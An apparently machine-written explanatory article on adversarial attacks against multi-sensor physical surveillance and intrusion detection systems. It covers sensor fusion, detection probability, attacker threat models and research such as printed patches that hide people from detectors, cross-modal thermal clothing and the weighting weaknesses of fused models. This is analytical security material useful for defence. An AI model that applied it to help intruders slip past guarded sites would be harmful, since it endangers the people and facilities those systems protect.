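# Adversarial attacks on multi-sensor surveillance and intrusion detection systems

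## How a surveillance system combines its sensors

A physical intrusion detection system monitors a place and raises an alarm when somebody enters it without permission. (Software that looks for hackers on a computer network has the same name but is a different subject.) Such systems guard prisons, power stations, borders and solar farms, and many now combine several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, thermal imagers, microphones and motion detectors. Engineers call each kind of sensing a modality. Sensor fusion means combining data or decisions from several sensors into one estimate or alarm.

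Surveillance systems combine, or fuse, data from several sensors so that an intruder is harder to miss. A person reflects light, gives off heat, makes noise and shakes the ground, and someone who hides one of these traces will probably still leave the others. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the sensors, or the software that interprets their signals, miss a real intruder or report one who is not there. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the system combines its sensors, so the difficulty can differ greatly between two sites with identical sensors.

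### One intruder, from the fence to the control room

Much of the public engineering literature comes from nuclear security, where regulators publish technical guidance. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides detection into sensing an intruder, communicating the alarm, and assessing whether the alarm is real. A modern system with several sensors has a few more steps.

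When someone climbs a fence, each sensor along it turns some physical effect of the climber into an electrical signal or an image. Signal processing then removes what the designers consider irrelevant. For example, a microwave motion sensor adjusts its gain to compensate for slow changes in the weather, and a thermal camera's processor evens out differences between the camera's pixels.

The next step is detection. A simple sensor registers a detection when its signal exceeds a threshold. A camera system usually uses a neural network called an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it finds in the frame and attaches a label, such as "person", and a confidence score. The software keeps only the boxes that score above a set level, so it does not pass on a climber who scores just below it to the rest of the system.

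Fusion then merges or compares the results from the different sensors, although in some designs it happens before detection. A tracker links detections over time, so that forty boxes in forty frames are treated as one person moving towards the building. If the result meets the alarm conditions, the software sends the control room an alarm with live video and a recording of the moments before and after. An operator judges from the pictures whether they show an intruder or an animal such as a fox.

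Bowen and colleagues treat the last step, assessment, as essential: "Detection without assessment is not considered detection." In their test procedures, a small person crawls along the fence at night, at the far end of a camera's zone, while an operator at the monitor tries to classify what is there.

### What each sensor measures

A visible-light camera records the light a scene reflects. It gives the most detail of any common sensor, but it fails in darkness, glare, fog, or scenes with deep shadow next to bright light. Bushes and walls block its view, and moving branches and car headlights can trigger false alarms in the software that analyses its video.

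A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. The human body radiates mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so the camera can detect a person without a lamp. It relies on a temperature difference between the person and the background, so a person is hard to distinguish on a night when the ground is about as warm as their clothing. Rain, fog and smoke also weaken the image, according to SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from a research project on AI for protecting infrastructure such as seaports.

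Microphones measure changes in air pressure. They can pick up footsteps or the sound of someone cutting a fence out of view of every camera, but wind, traffic and machinery drown out quiet sounds, and a single microphone gives little idea of where a sound came from.

A passive infrared (PIR) sensor also depends on heat but, unlike a thermal camera, forms no image. A lens or mirror divides its field of view into segments, and a person who crosses from one segment to the next changes the heat that reaches the detector chip. Bowen and colleagues report that a difference of 1 °C is enough on some models. Sunlight on a floor, a heater or an insect inside the housing can produce a similar change. A sensor can also miss a person if furniture blocks its view or the room is close to body temperature. PIR sensors respond best to someone who walks across their view and worst to someone who walks straight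 towards them.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works in darkness and fog, but metal structures can bounce the waves and create "ghost" targets. Seismic sensors detect vibration in the ground, but passing traffic and heavy machinery also shake the ground. DSIAC's *Unattended ground sensor survey* includes a seismic sensor the size of a coffee cup that reports footsteps and vehicles to a control station miles away. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to map distances in three dimensions, but fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses.

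These weaknesses overlap. Fog degrades both the visible and the thermal camera. A hot afternoon that warms the walls to body temperature weakens the thermal camera and the PIR sensor for the same reason. A site with four modalities may therefore have rather fewer than four independent chances to detect a person, even before anyone tries to deceive it.

### Early, mid and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw inputs. For example, a designer might align a thermal image with a visible one and feed both into a single network as one image with an extra channel. Mid fusion combines features, the intermediate numerical descriptions that a network computes from its inputs. Each sensor has its own first layers, and all the sensors share the last ones. Late fusion uses a separate, complete model for each sensor and combines only their outputs.

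Papers use different names for these stages. Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019) call them data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*. SINTRA uses "early" and "late" as above, but its third category, hybrid fusion, is a mixture of early and late fusion, not mid fusion.

The fusion stage determines how much control engineers have over each sensor's weight. In early and mid fusion, training sets the weights, and an engineer cannot easily read them off the finished network. Roheda and colleagues warn that if some sensors fail and nobody detects it in time, the whole system's performance can drop sharply, and that ignoring a broken sensor has drawbacks too. They were considering damage rather than attacks, but a network that gives one sensor a heavy weight will give the same weight to false readings from it, whatever the cause, unless the designers add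 some check.

Late fusion can be a simple rule that raises the alarm if any sensor detects something (OR), if all of them do (AND), or if at least k of n do. The most common hardware example is the dual-technology sensor, which puts a PIR sensor and a microwave or ultrasonic sensor in one casing. Most of these use AND, and both sensors have to react within a user-adjustable interval, usually a few seconds, because they will not detect the same person at the same instant.

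No single position suits both sensors in a shared casing, because microwave and ultrasonic sensors respond best to somebody approaching them, while PIR sensors respond best to somebody crossing in front. At high-risk sites, Bowen and colleagues prefer two separately mounted sensors, each in the place that suits it. They note that manufacturers' usual AND setting is not normally recommended at such sites, since the pair detects fewer intruders than either sensor would alone.

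### Cueing: one sensor points another

The sensors in a dual-technology unit run side by side, while cueing puts sensors in sequence, so that a detection by one wakes or aims the next. A current example is SensoGuard's Seismic Shield Pro, a perimeter system that Correctional News' *Perimeter Security System* listed in April 2026 as a product for large and critical sites.

According to SensoGuard, the buried seismic sensors in its *Seismic Shield Pro* form a detection strip 6 metres wide around the site. When they register a disturbance, the system turns a pan-tilt-zoom (PTZ) camera towards the spot. A neural network then examines the video to determine whether it shows a real threat, such as a person or a vehicle, or something harmless. If the network confirms a threat, the software raises an alarm, and the camera follows the intruder while the operator decides what to do. For sites without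 a control room, a remote mode sends the alert to a local alarm or a phone. SensoGuard claims that bypassing the strip is "virtually impossible" but gives no test figures with the claim.

SensoGuard says in *Dual-Layer Detection* that the user gets a verified alert if the seismic sensor and the camera have both reported something. This is also an AND rule, with the camera moving between the two reports.

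Nuclear sites normally arrange their cameras differently. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of US training slides on protecting research reactors, makes fixed cameras the standard for assessing alarms, with complete coverage of the sensor zone at all times. It leaves pan-tilt-zoom (PTZ) cameras to general surveillance and to following an intruder. A PTZ camera can cover a long stretch of fence, but it points in only one direction at a time and relies on the cue to aim it, and an attacker can try to interfere with that cue.

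### Detection probability and nuisance alarms

Regulators judge all of these arrangements by their probability of detection (PD), the chance that the system detects an intruder who is really there. The National Nuclear Security Administration writes it as a product:

$$P_D = P_S \times P_A$$

Here $P_S$ is the probability that a sensor raises an alarm, and $P_A$ is the probability that the assessment of that alarm is correct. If both are 0.9, PD is 0.81. Even with an excellent sensor, PD is low if operators dismiss its alarms.

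Sites measure a sensor's probability of detection (PD) with walk tests, in which a tester repeatedly walks the same path through the detection zone at about 30 centimetres per second. Bowen and colleagues give the usual standard as a PD of at least 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and they write that 29 detections in 30 walks would establish it. That looks slightly generous, because by the ordinary binomial calculation a sensor with a true PD of exactly 90 per cent passes such a test about 18 per cent of the time. The confidence is therefore about 82 per cent; 30 out of 30 would reach 95. Testers also crawl, walk very slowly and concentrate on the approaches where detection is hardest. The larger limitation is that no tester in these procedures carries an object designed to mislead a neural network, so the PD does not measure how well the sensor detects an intruder who does.

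The nuisance alarm rate is the number of alarms in a given period caused by something harmless, such as an animal, wind in a fence or a puddle rippling in front of a microwave sensor. Bowen and colleagues use "false alarm" only for alarms caused by the equipment itself, through poor design or a failing part, while vendors often use the term for both. Making any single sensor more sensitive raises both PD and the nuisance alarm rate, since a setting sensitive enough to detect a careful intruder will also detect more foxes.

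Reducing nuisance alarms is a main reason people buy sensor fusion. Electricity Today's *Reducing nuisance alarm rates from on site security systems*, written for utilities, says that even a fairly low nuisance alarm rate makes operators complacent. Complacency also lowers $P_A$ for real alarms. *Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (2022), a trade article in Campus Security Today, claims that fusing fence sensors with video analytics will "virtually" eliminate nuisance alarms from wind, debris and harmless passers-by. It says each sensor can then run at a higher sensitivity because the fusion software filters the result, and that true fusion does more than simple AND and OR logic. An NRC guide to perimeter alarms says only that a combination of sensors may be desirable in certain environments, to raise the probability of detection and lower false alarm rates.

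Requiring two sensors to trigger together reduces false alarms mostly because unrelated causes seldom coincide. Wind may rattle a fence sensor many times a night and headlights may trigger the video software just as often, but the two will seldom happen within the same few seconds. This works less well where one cause can affect both sensors. Bowen and colleagues describe a draughty room in which moving air disturbs an ultrasonic sensor and the resulting temperature changes disturb the PIR sensor beside it, which makes simultaneous alarms more likely.

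A filter that suppresses alarms supported by only one sensor will also suppress true alarms when only one sensor detects the intruder. For example, it may reject an alarm triggered by a person deliberately hidden from the camera, just as it would reject one triggered by a fox that the camera does not classify as a threat.

### Hiding a person from a camera

Research on hiding people from detectors has a vocabulary of its own. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone has chosen in order to make a model err. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, write it like this: a model $h_\theta$ gives the correct answer $y$ for an input $x$, and the attacker looks for a small change $\sigma$ such that

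$$h_\theta(x+\sigma) \neq y, \qquad \|\sigma\|_p < \eta$$

The second condition keeps the change below a size $\eta$, often so small that a person would not notice it. An attacker who can edit the image file can use changes this faint. Printing, lighting and distance wipe them out, so an attacker in front of a real camera uses a bold pattern on a shirt or a board, even though people can see it.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes to the input will degrade its performance most. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can try a transfer attack, which means building the attack on an available model and hoping it also works on the one at the site. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, and often count each image as a trial.

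The standard early example of an attack on person detection comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which used a printed square patch to attack YOLOv2, an object detector of the time. The patch is about 40 centimetres on each side, and a person holds it in front of the body. In this white-box attack, the researchers left the detector unchanged and optimised the patch's pixels to lower the detector's score for the presence of any object. They varied the patch's angle, size and brightness during optimisation so that it would still work when filmed.

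Thys and colleagues then pasted the patch digitally onto people in a set of pedestrian photographs. The detector found 26 per cent of the people it had found without the patch, which is an ASR of about 74 per cent per person. A patch of random noise alone hid 13 per cent. The printed patch also worked quite well on video, but they gave no success rate for it and found that its position on the body mattered. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

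The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Even in 2019 it was weak evidence about a guarded fence, because it tested one detector, took its measured result from still photographs, and included no second sensor. It is a clear example of a single-modality attack, which alters what one kind of sensor receives and leaves the others unaffected. The printed pattern does not change the vibration that reaches a buried seismic sensor when the person carrying the pattern takes a step.

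## Who attacks these systems and what they can reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can touch. Without one, an attack success rate is hard to interpret, because a pattern that works for a researcher with full access to the detector may be useless to a burglar. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised much of the field for skipping this step. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real product or service whose attackers would face those limits.

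### Goals, knowledge, access and timing

Most intruders want a missed detection, and any mistake that prevents the alarm will do, whether the software labels a climber as a dog or draws no box at all. Other attackers want to cause so many false alarms that the guards stop responding. Attackers may also want to be misidentified if the system recognises faces or follows people from one camera to the next. Getting a door to open is harder than evading a list of banned visitors, because the attacker has to match someone who is allowed in rather than just look like somebody else. Attackers can also try to put the system out of service. Anderson (2020) writes in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, that an attacker need only make a burglar alarm stop working or convince the guards that they cannot rely on it.

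Most real attackers have knowledge somewhere between the white-box and black-box extremes. They may know the make of a camera but not which detector analyses its video. At a site with several sensors, it also helps to know which stretch of fence has no thermal camera, whether an alarm needs one sensor or two, and how long the guards take to arrive. An attacker can learn some of this by watching from the road or reading vendors' brochures, without knowing anything about neural networks.

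Access determines which sensors an attacker can influence. Someone who can only enter the scene can wear things, carry them or leave them in view. An attacker with a line of sight to a sensor can shine light at it from outside the fence, and one within radio range can interfere with a radar or a wireless link. Network access can expose more sensors, since someone who controls the video server can alter the output of every camera connected to it. SINTRA lists software libraries, pretrained models, cloud services and sensor manufacturers as parts of the supply chain, and warns that a compromise in any of them can affect the whole system.

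Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. At a guarded site, the owner usually commits first, installing a system and leaving it in place for years, and the attacker then designs something to beat it. The system also gets worse over those years. Anderson mentions plants that grow up into sensor beams, fences that go slack and guards who stop paying attention.

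### Why a fixed site is different

Much of the published work on fooling fused sensors concerns driving, where the attacker leaves an object by the road and cannot choose the time, speed or angle at which a car arrives. At a guarded site, the attacker moves around fixed sensors. Anyone who walks past can see which way a camera on a pole is pointing, and a patient attacker can spend weeks watching how the guards respond when animals set off alarms. The attacker can then pick a foggy night and the part of the fence with the fewest sensors.

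In other ways the intruder has a harder job than someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. The deceptive object usually has to travel with the person, like the patch that Thys and colleagues tested, and keep working while the person walks, climbs and turns, from the far end of the camera's view to the building. Misreading the road for a second or two may be enough to make a car crash, but an intruder who takes a minute to cross the detection zone has to avoid meeting the alarm conditions for the whole minute.

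A person may also review the alarm. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a restricted area where cameras search for the faces of banned people while guards check that everyone's face is uncovered. An attacker's disguise must look natural to the guards, but it need not resemble the attacker. Without guards, the attacker could wear anything. Many intrusion detection systems fall between these cases because the operator sees the video only after an alarm. A garish printed pattern would make any operator suspicious, but the operator may never see it if it prevents the alarm.

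### Burglars, insiders and states

Anderson borrows a US Army expert's classification of intruders into four types: a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell, a habitual burglar with seven convictions, a professional art thief who knows how to tamper with alarms, and the leader of a state-backed cell with a dozen agents and expert technical support. According to Anderson, the physical defences of banks and computer rooms tend to be designed with the art thief in mind, while the operators of a nuclear power station have to plan for the cell.

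Addicts and habitual burglars have no reason to train a neural network, because the tricks that Anderson lists for getting past individual sensors need little skill. They include vaulting a fence fitted with vibration sensors and moving very slowly past a motion detector. Professionals prepare more carefully but may not attack the sensors. In 2015 a gang drilled through the concrete wall of a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, and took £14 million in diamonds. The ringleader had posed as a telephone engineer to tamper with the security system, and then jammed the alarm signal. Anderson thinks a sophisticated attacker is at least as likely to attack the communications as the sensors.

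Insiders already have access that a burglar would have to gain. A cleaner can disable a window switch during the day, and an engineer who handles the training data can poison it so that a detector overlooks something. SINTRA warns that such poisoning may make a model systematically ignore particular threats, and that this may go unnoticed until the system is in use. Insiders can also be coerced. In 2006 robbers took the manager of a cash depot in Kent and his family hostage, forced him to let them in, and left with £53 million. Adding another type of sensor does little against an attacker who controls someone authorised to open the door. High-value sites with capable defenders therefore require two people to carry out alarm maintenance and testing. Even dual control can fail, as when the Provisional IRA kidnapped two keyholders of the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004.

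A state can combine all of these routes. It can also buy the same cameras and detectors that the site uses, experiment on them in private and pay for a purpose-built disguise. This makes a state the most plausible user of the attacks in the research literature, although it also has the most alternatives to them.

One of those alternatives, breaking into the network, is getting cheaper for everyone. SINTRA cites a Stanford study from December 2025 in which a group of AI agents searched an enterprise network of 8,000 machines for security holes. The agents found nine valid ones, outperformed 90 per cent of the human professionals and cost 18 dollars an hour. The study did not test a surveillance system, but cameras and recorders often run on similar networks.

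### RAND's study of a three-sensor system

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied whether a state with these options would choose adversarial attacks. They finished the research in August 2021 and reported it in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense.

The study uses a fictional near-future scenario in which a US force called Blue is searching for a valuable object belonging to an enemy called Red. Blue has optical cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and signals intelligence. SAR builds up an image from radar echoes as the sensor moves, and signals intelligence in this study means intercepted communications. People have time to look at only a small part of this material, so neural networks analyse each feed. A fusion system then compares the networks' detections (late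 fusion), and people check the positive results.

Red can use stealth to hide an object from Blue's software, decoys to produce false detections that waste the time of Blue's reviewers, or both. Zhang and colleagues studied only stealth because their time and resources were limited and their sponsor preferred it. They also left out attacks through Blue's computer network, partly because an enemy with that access could do something more destructive than alter a few pixels.

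The researchers first measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's software. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, of ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and shifts every pixel a small step in that direction. When Red did not have Blue's model, it trained a substitute and used a transfer attack.

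| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the design or the training data (black-box) | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design of the network only | 15% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the trained weights (white-box) | 8% |

Even the black-box attack left the classifier only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 10 per cent among ten equally common classes. Complete knowledge gave Red an advantage of just ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues still advise the US military to keep its models and training data secret, though they acknowledge that such details helped Red only a little here. They also tested a defence in which Blue splits its training data into three parts, trains a model on each and keeps two models in reserve in case Red steals the one in use. This lowered accuracy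 under the black-box attack to only 10 to 12 per cent, because models trained on less data were weaker.

These attacks altered image files directly. To test attacks outdoors, the team put printed patches on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, then drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patches were white-box attacks on three object detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. Adding patches to the images digitally cut detection to nearly zero for all three.

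The printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet, they could make a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the pattern was too small for the camera to resolve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch meant for real surveillance aircraft, which view targets from much higher and farther away, might have to be at least as large as a football field. The detectors were not very good even without a patch. None had learned "Jeep" as a category, and one often classified the Jeep as a building.

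For radar, the researchers simulated small corner reflectors, metal shapes that show up as bright spots in a radar image. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score, from 0.57 to 0.32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 0.56. A bright spot may also attract attention, and Blue could send a camera to look at it. Radio transmitters might hide an object from both the software and human analysts, and if so, Red has no reason to use a trick that works only on the software.

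The signals experiment tested a model that identifies speakers from recordings of Mandarin speech. Its average accuracy was 82 per cent. An adversarial attack that adds almost inaudible noise reduced this to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. Turning the volume down reduced it to 75 per cent.

RAND did not test the complete three-sensor system. It argued for fusion mainly on the grounds that adversarial attacks at the time were limited to a single modality. A printed patch over a vehicle, for example, would not fool a radar or stop Blue from intercepting the vehicle's radio. RAND also cited, as a warning, a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car with cameras, radar and LiDAR hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6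 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

No one attacked the sensors in Arizona, but two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and a majority vote among them would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a fusion system that keeps a continuous record of each object and matches every new detection to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is.

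### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They say that other methods of hiding are cheaper, more practical and often more effective, and that sensor fusion reduces the risk further. They acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible combinations of model and attack, and that they did not examine how well decoys would work. The CIFAR-10 experiment was a demonstration on a toy dataset, and they advise the military to repeat it on the models it uses.

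The drone result is good evidence about aircraft, but it does not apply well to a fixed site. The patches failed at long range, and Zhang and colleagues add that Red cannot control the angle from which Blue films. An intruder at a fixed site can see where the camera is, and walks towards the building until the camera is close enough to resolve a pattern on their clothes. The 100-foot limit also depended on patch size and camera resolution.

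RAND also argues that Blue could track a vehicle even if a patch hid it in 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, Blue would still detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues think is enough. They note that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If errors were unrelated, someone who crosses a camera's view in 20 seconds would have a chance of $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2 per cent, of staying hidden throughout. If the outcome could change only once a second, the chance would be $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. The chance for a real camera is probably somewhere between these figures, and a 99 per cent success rate outdoors is itself very optimistic for the attacker.

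Most of the measured support for the claim that simpler methods work better comes from the speech experiment, which made a lopsided comparison. The researchers took an attack designed to fool transcription software and used it against software that identifies speakers, so it is not surprising that static did better. They also mention a newer black-box attack, designed for speaker recognition, that succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests, though such tests typically take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

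Research since 2021 shows that attacks are no longer limited to a single type of sensor. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews several that work on visible and infrared cameras together, including clothing that the wearer activates with heat. It also describes printed patches that make tracking software confuse one person with another. These patches are a problem for RAND's proposal to rely on a continuous record of each object.

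These newer attacks still target cameras. A coat that fools a visible and a thermal camera does nothing to hide a radio transmission, so RAND's reasoning holds for its own three sensors, and probably for a fence with a buried seismic sensor. It is much weaker for a site that has only visible and thermal cameras. It is less clear how reassuring the lack of attacks on more varied combinations is, because few people have tried them. According to SINTRA, far fewer papers on detecting anomalies and threats test coordinated attacks, such as those on video and sound together, than test missing or corrupted data.

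### Ordinary concealment

Gilmer and colleagues argued before RAND's study that simpler methods beat adversarial ones. They used the example of a stop sign, a common target in research on self-driving cars. Designing a subtle pattern for the sign takes expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the car's actual software. An attacker without that expertise can knock the sign over, which works from every angle and in any light.

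In the best-known example from surveillance, eight US Marines evaded a system that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, had built to detect people. Hauptman (2023) retells the story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, an article for Task & Purpose. DARPA challenged the Marines to touch the sensor without being detected. All eight succeeded, because the system had learned little beyond what a walking person looks like. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

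This anecdote concerns one detector, and better training might well have taught it to recognise a somersault. But it shows that soldiers with no access to the model could find its weaknesses within a day. A second type of sensor might have changed the outcome. A microphone could have picked up the giggling from under the cardboard box, and a seismic sensor could probably have detected two people somersaulting for 300 metres.

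Ordinary concealment also avoids the problem of transfer, because a wall hides a person from visible and thermal cameras whatever software analyses the images. It hides them from the operator too. A disguise aimed only at the software makes more sense on open, well-lit ground, where there is no cover and a moving cardboard box would look odd to a guard.

Evidence on what real attackers do comes mostly from computer networks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real-world attacker who had computed gradients, which most white-box attacks rely on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion and argues that the most practical attacks there are simple, blind changes that require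 no knowledge of the model.

Burglars are probably no more likely than hackers to use mathematical methods, but the absence of known cases at physical sites is weaker evidence than it seems. An intruder who evades the detector sets off no alarm, and if nothing is obviously missing, the site may have no reason to check the recording.

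## How the attack surface differs from a single sensor's

A system's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to influence it. Adding a thermal camera to a visible-light camera enlarges the attack surface, because the attacker can also target the second input and the software that combines the two. However, the attacker may now have to corrupt both inputs. Whether the second camera makes the system easier or harder to attack depends on how the system combines its sensors and on whether the same events cause them to fail.

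### The attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually treat an attack on a neural network as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the change to the input that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended this to a network with any number of sensors.

Suppose a network $f$ with trained parameters $\theta$ receives inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ from $n$ sensors, and the correct answer is $y$. A loss function $L$ gives a larger number the further the network's output is from $y$. The attacker chooses a set $I$ of sensors to attack and solves

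$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1 * m_1,\;\ldots,\;x_n+\delta_n * m_n;\;\theta),\;y\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon_i\ \text{ for } i\in I, \qquad \delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin I$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to sensor $i$'s input and $\epsilon_i$ is the largest change allowed. Wang and colleagues measured the size of a change by the largest change to any single value ($p=\infty$). The mask $m_i$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to part of the input, such as the area of an image covered by a person's coat. In Wang and colleagues' driving experiments, the attack could alter either the whole input or only the areas containing cars.

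The attack is single-modality if $I$ contains only the visible-light camera, and cross-modal if it also contains the thermal camera. With only one input ($n=1$), the formula describes an ordinary attack on a single-sensor classifier. The formula also covers false alarms. If the scene is empty, $y$ is "no person", and the attacker increases the loss by making the network report somebody.

The formula treats the changes to different sensors as separate choices. This is realistic for an attacker who has broken into the network and can edit each data stream. An intruder in a coat has less freedom because the same coat affects what every sensor receives, and a fabric that holds in body heat may also look different to the visible-light camera. The formula's best solution may therefore combine changes that no real object could produce, so the formula tends to overstate what a person on foot can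 do.

### Bounds in pixels, degrees and metres

Each bound $\epsilon_i$ is in its own sensor's units. Wang and colleagues measured changes to images in colour intensity and changes to LiDAR data in metres, and they point out that the two are not directly comparable. When they trained detectors on attacked examples, they mostly used bounds of 2 colour units and 0.3 metres. A colour change of 2 is barely visible if the scale runs from 0 to 255, but 0.3 metres is roughly the thickness of a person.

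Even when each bound is expressed as a percentage of its sensor's full range, equal percentages can require very different amounts of effort. Anyone with a printer can change the brightness of a shirt by 10 per cent of a visible-light camera's range, with sharp edges wherever they like. On a thermal camera that covers 100 °C, 10 per cent is 10 °C, which the attacker would have to produce with insulation or a heat source. Heat also spreads through fabric and blurs the pattern.

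The same bound can also affect two models differently. Wang and colleagues reduced the LiDAR bound to 0.15 metres for AVOD, a camera–LiDAR detector that was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than their other models. AVOD converts the laser points into a view from above, which preserves every shift in their positions. The other models convert them into a depth map, which smooths out some shifts. Whether one sensor is harder to attack than another therefore depends on the bounds and the processing. For a guarded site, the useful bounds are the changes an intruder could make there.

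### Overturning a fused score through one sensor

The simplest way to combine features from two sensors is a weighted sum. The system multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose an intruder scores 0.8 above the threshold. The visible-light camera supplies 100 features with a weight of 0.05 each, and the thermal camera supplies the rest. An attacker who can change each visible-light feature by up to 0.2 lowers all of them by that amount, and the score falls by

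$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1.0$$

The score is now 0.2 below the threshold, so there is no alarm. The unchanged thermal input still shows a warm person, but it contributes too little to make up the difference.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the general form of this argument for single-input models. If a model has $n$ features with an average weight of size $m$, an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can move the score by up to $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes more. With 1,000 features at the same weight, a change of 0.02 to each would be enough.

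Random errors are much less dangerous because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 features rose or fell by 0.2 at random, the change in the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a fall of 0.8 would be eight standard deviations from the mean. A fused system can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against deliberate changes of the same size.

Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an ordinary image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the line between them crosses more bends than a line in a random direction. Even so, in one of the experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89 per cent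 of handwritten digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, which RAND also used. The weighted sum explains how small changes add up, but it cannot predict how far a real network's score will move.

Training may also make the network rely heavily on one sensor. In the example, the visible-light features have a total weight of 5. Suppose 80 of them describe something the thermal camera also records, such as a person's outline, but training has given the thermal versions no weight. A designer could move half the weight of those 80 features to the thermal versions. If the two versions have identical values, the score for an unaltered scene stays the same. But the total visible-light weight falls to 3, so the attack lowers the score by only 0.6 and the alarm still sounds.

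Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, proved that a linear model can make no errors on clean data and still be very vulnerable to corruption in one source. Good performance in normal conditions therefore does not show how much the model relies on each source. Balancing that reliance by hand is also hard in a real network because, as they note, engineers seldom know which parts of an input carry information that the sources share.

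*Event Driven Fusion* (2019) tested a seismic sensor and an acoustic sensor, both common at guarded sites. The seismic sensor alone was correct 85 per cent of the time and the acoustic sensor alone 68 per cent, while the two together reached 92 per cent. With the acoustic sensor damaged, the fused system still scored 86 per cent, but with the seismic sensor damaged it scored only 68 per cent, about the same as the acoustic sensor alone. An attacker who knew this would concentrate on the seismic sensor, though the experiment tested damage rather than deliberate attacks.

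### Decision rules under attack

The effect of an attack is easier to calculate when each sensor only reports yes or no. Suppose each sensor detects an intruder with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.01 in any given minute. If the sensors' errors are independent, the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ sensors report something is

$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

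With $p=0.9$ this gives the probability of detection, and with $p=0.01$ it gives the probability of a false alarm. An attacker can stop a sensor from ever reporting anything, or force it to fire all the time.

| Decision rule | No attack: detection / false alarm | One sensor silenced | One sensor forced to fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR, two sensors | 0.99 / 0.0199 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 1 / 1 |
| AND, two sensors | 0.81 / 0.0001 | 0 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.01 |
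| At least 2 of 3 | 0.972 / 0.0003 | 0.81 / 0.0001 | 0.99 / 0.0199 |

Without an attack, OR misses only the 1 per cent of intruders that both sensors miss, but it produces about 200 times as many false alarms as AND. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of US military design criteria for intrusion detection systems, describes OR as more secure but recommends AND where nuisance alarms are a concern.

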